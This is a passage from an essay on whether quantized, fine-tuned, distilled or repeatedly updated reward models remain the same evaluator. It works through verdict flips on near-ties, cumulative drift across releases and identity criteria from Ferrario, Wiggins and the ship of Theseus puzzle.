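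A team can avoid this by deciding what counts as close before looking at the copy. For example, it could set aside pairs where the original reward model's preference is below 55% (a margin below 0.2). The same test then applies to every copy, although the 55% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

#### Common training history

If two models share a history, there is reason to expect them to agree on texts that nobody has tested. A quantized copy starts from the original's weights and changes each one slightly, so its judgements of new texts should usually match. The lookup table gives no such reason. A model can also keep leanings from earlier training that the latest training data don't remove, which is why Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model means choosing values as well as performance.

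But a model fine-tuned from a reward model can judge differently from the original, even reversing its refusal policy. Ferrario gives the example of two hospitals that buy copies of the same tool for finding bone fractures. One hospital retrains its copy often on carefully chosen data, while the other retrains its copy rarely and on poorer data. The copies soon perform differently, and Ferrario concludes that they are no longer identical despite their common origin.

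#### Combining the accounts

None of the four accounts works well for every purpose, but rankings and history make up for some of each other's weaknesses. According to Ferrario, the philosopher David Wiggins held that an artefact remains the same only if a continuous material path connects its earlier and later states and it still performs the same function. A similar test for evaluators would require close agreement on a fresh sample and a shared history that makes agreement likely elsewhere. The lookup table fails the history requirement, and the copy with reversed verdicts fails the agreement requirement.

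A distilled student is harder to classify, because it learned from its teacher's outputs but may have a different base model. Beckmann and Butlin describe two approaches that would treat it differently. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well enough, so a student with nearly the same verdicts could count as having nearly the same preferences. Representationalists would also look for internal representations that play the right role. They might find that the student reaches the same verdicts for different reasons, such as rewarding length where the teacher rewards completeness. The two models would then judge a long but incomplete answer differently.

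### Whether a near-tie is a judgement

A defender of persistence could argue that a near-tie was never a judgement, so a flip doesn't reverse one. With a margin of 0.1, for example, the higher-scoring answer has only a 52% chance of being preferred under the reward model.

This is reasonable if we use the verdict as evidence of quality, since we learn very little from a 52% preference about which answer is better. But best-of-N returns the top-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.1 or by 10, so a flip between near-tied candidates can change what the user receives.

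Near-ties can also follow a pattern. Suppose a reward model compares 10,000 pairs of equally good answers and gives the longer answer in each pair a margin of 0.1. A system that picks the higher-scoring answer will return the longer one every time. If quantization adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.31, as NF4 did to Qwen3-0.6B, and the noise model holds, the quantized copy will prefer the longer answer only about 53% of the time. Users would notice that answers had become shorter on average, even though only near-ties had flipped.

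If the errors are independent and average zero, however, the average margin would hardly change, because its typical error over 10,000 pairs is only 0.013. A policy trained on the scores could therefore still learn to write longer answers, even though the preference for length almost disappears from the verdicts on these near-ties.

Which pairs count as near-ties also depends on the alteration. With that amount of 4-bit noise, a margin of 0.5 has about a 35% chance of changing sign. If 8-bit rounding reduced the noise in proportion to the step size, the chance would be practically zero. The original reward model has the same margin in both cases, so it would be odd to say that it had a judgement about the pair only if its developers chose 8-bit rounding.

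Exact reruns give the same scores, so even a weak preference, such as a margin of 0.1, stays the same until someone changes the model or its setup.

### Ten small updates

The Athenians kept the ship of Theseus for centuries, replacing its planks as they decayed. Plutarch, in a passage reprinted in *The Ship of Theseus*, reports that philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Through Time* (2005) gives Irving Copi's more general version of the puzzle, which is that if a thing really changes, it seems that it can't be the same thing afterwards.

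An evaluator can resolve part of the puzzle by separating the product from its judgements. A company can call ten successive releases the same reward model, as the Athenians could call the repaired ship Theseus's, but the evaluator can still count how many judgements have changed.

Suppose each of ten updates flips 1% of verdicts. Since a pair has only two possible verdicts, one that flips twice is back where it started. The final verdict differs from the original only after an odd number of flips. If every verdict has an independent 1% chance of flipping at each update, the share that differs after ten updates is

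(1 − 0.98^10) / 2 ≈ 9.1%.

The total depends on which verdicts flip:

| Pattern of flips | Changed after 10 updates |
|---|---|
| Every update flips different verdicts | 10% |
| Flips are independent across all pairs | 9.1% |
| All flips fall among the same tenth of pairs, each with a 10% chance per update | 4.5% |

In the last pattern, the share levels off at 5% because the same near-ties keep flipping back and forth. With independent flips across all pairs, it keeps growing and reaches 43% after 100 updates. Real updates could follow any of these patterns. Repeated small disturbances would mostly affect near-ties, but a series of updates that all pushed towards longer answers could keep reversing verdicts that earlier updates had left unchanged.

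Each release in this example agrees with the one before it on 99% of pairs, but the last agrees with the original on only about 91%. Agreement on at least 99% of pairs therefore can't define sameness, because if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, A must be the same as C. Ferrario avoids distance-based definitions for this reason. He counts two AI systems as identical if they have the same function, the same requirements and equal levels of trustworthiness. In one of his toy examples, any system with at least 90% accuracy has the top level of trustworthiness.

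Being at the same level is a transitive relation, but accuracy alone is too loose a test for identity. Two reward models with 90% accuracy could count as identical while disagreeing on a fifth of all pairs. A boundary at 90% would also separate models with accuracies of 89.9% and 90.1%, while treating models with 90.1% and 99% as equal.

Under Ferrario's approach, each organisation chooses its own requirements, so a team could add one for churn, such as agreement with the tested version on at least 99% of a fixed set of pairs. This prevents the gradual drift in the example, as long as the team compares every release with the tested version and not just with the previous release. Two copies that meet the requirement could still disagree with each other on up to 2% of the pairs. When an update changes verdicts on purpose, the team has to test the new version and use it as the reference for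 later ones.
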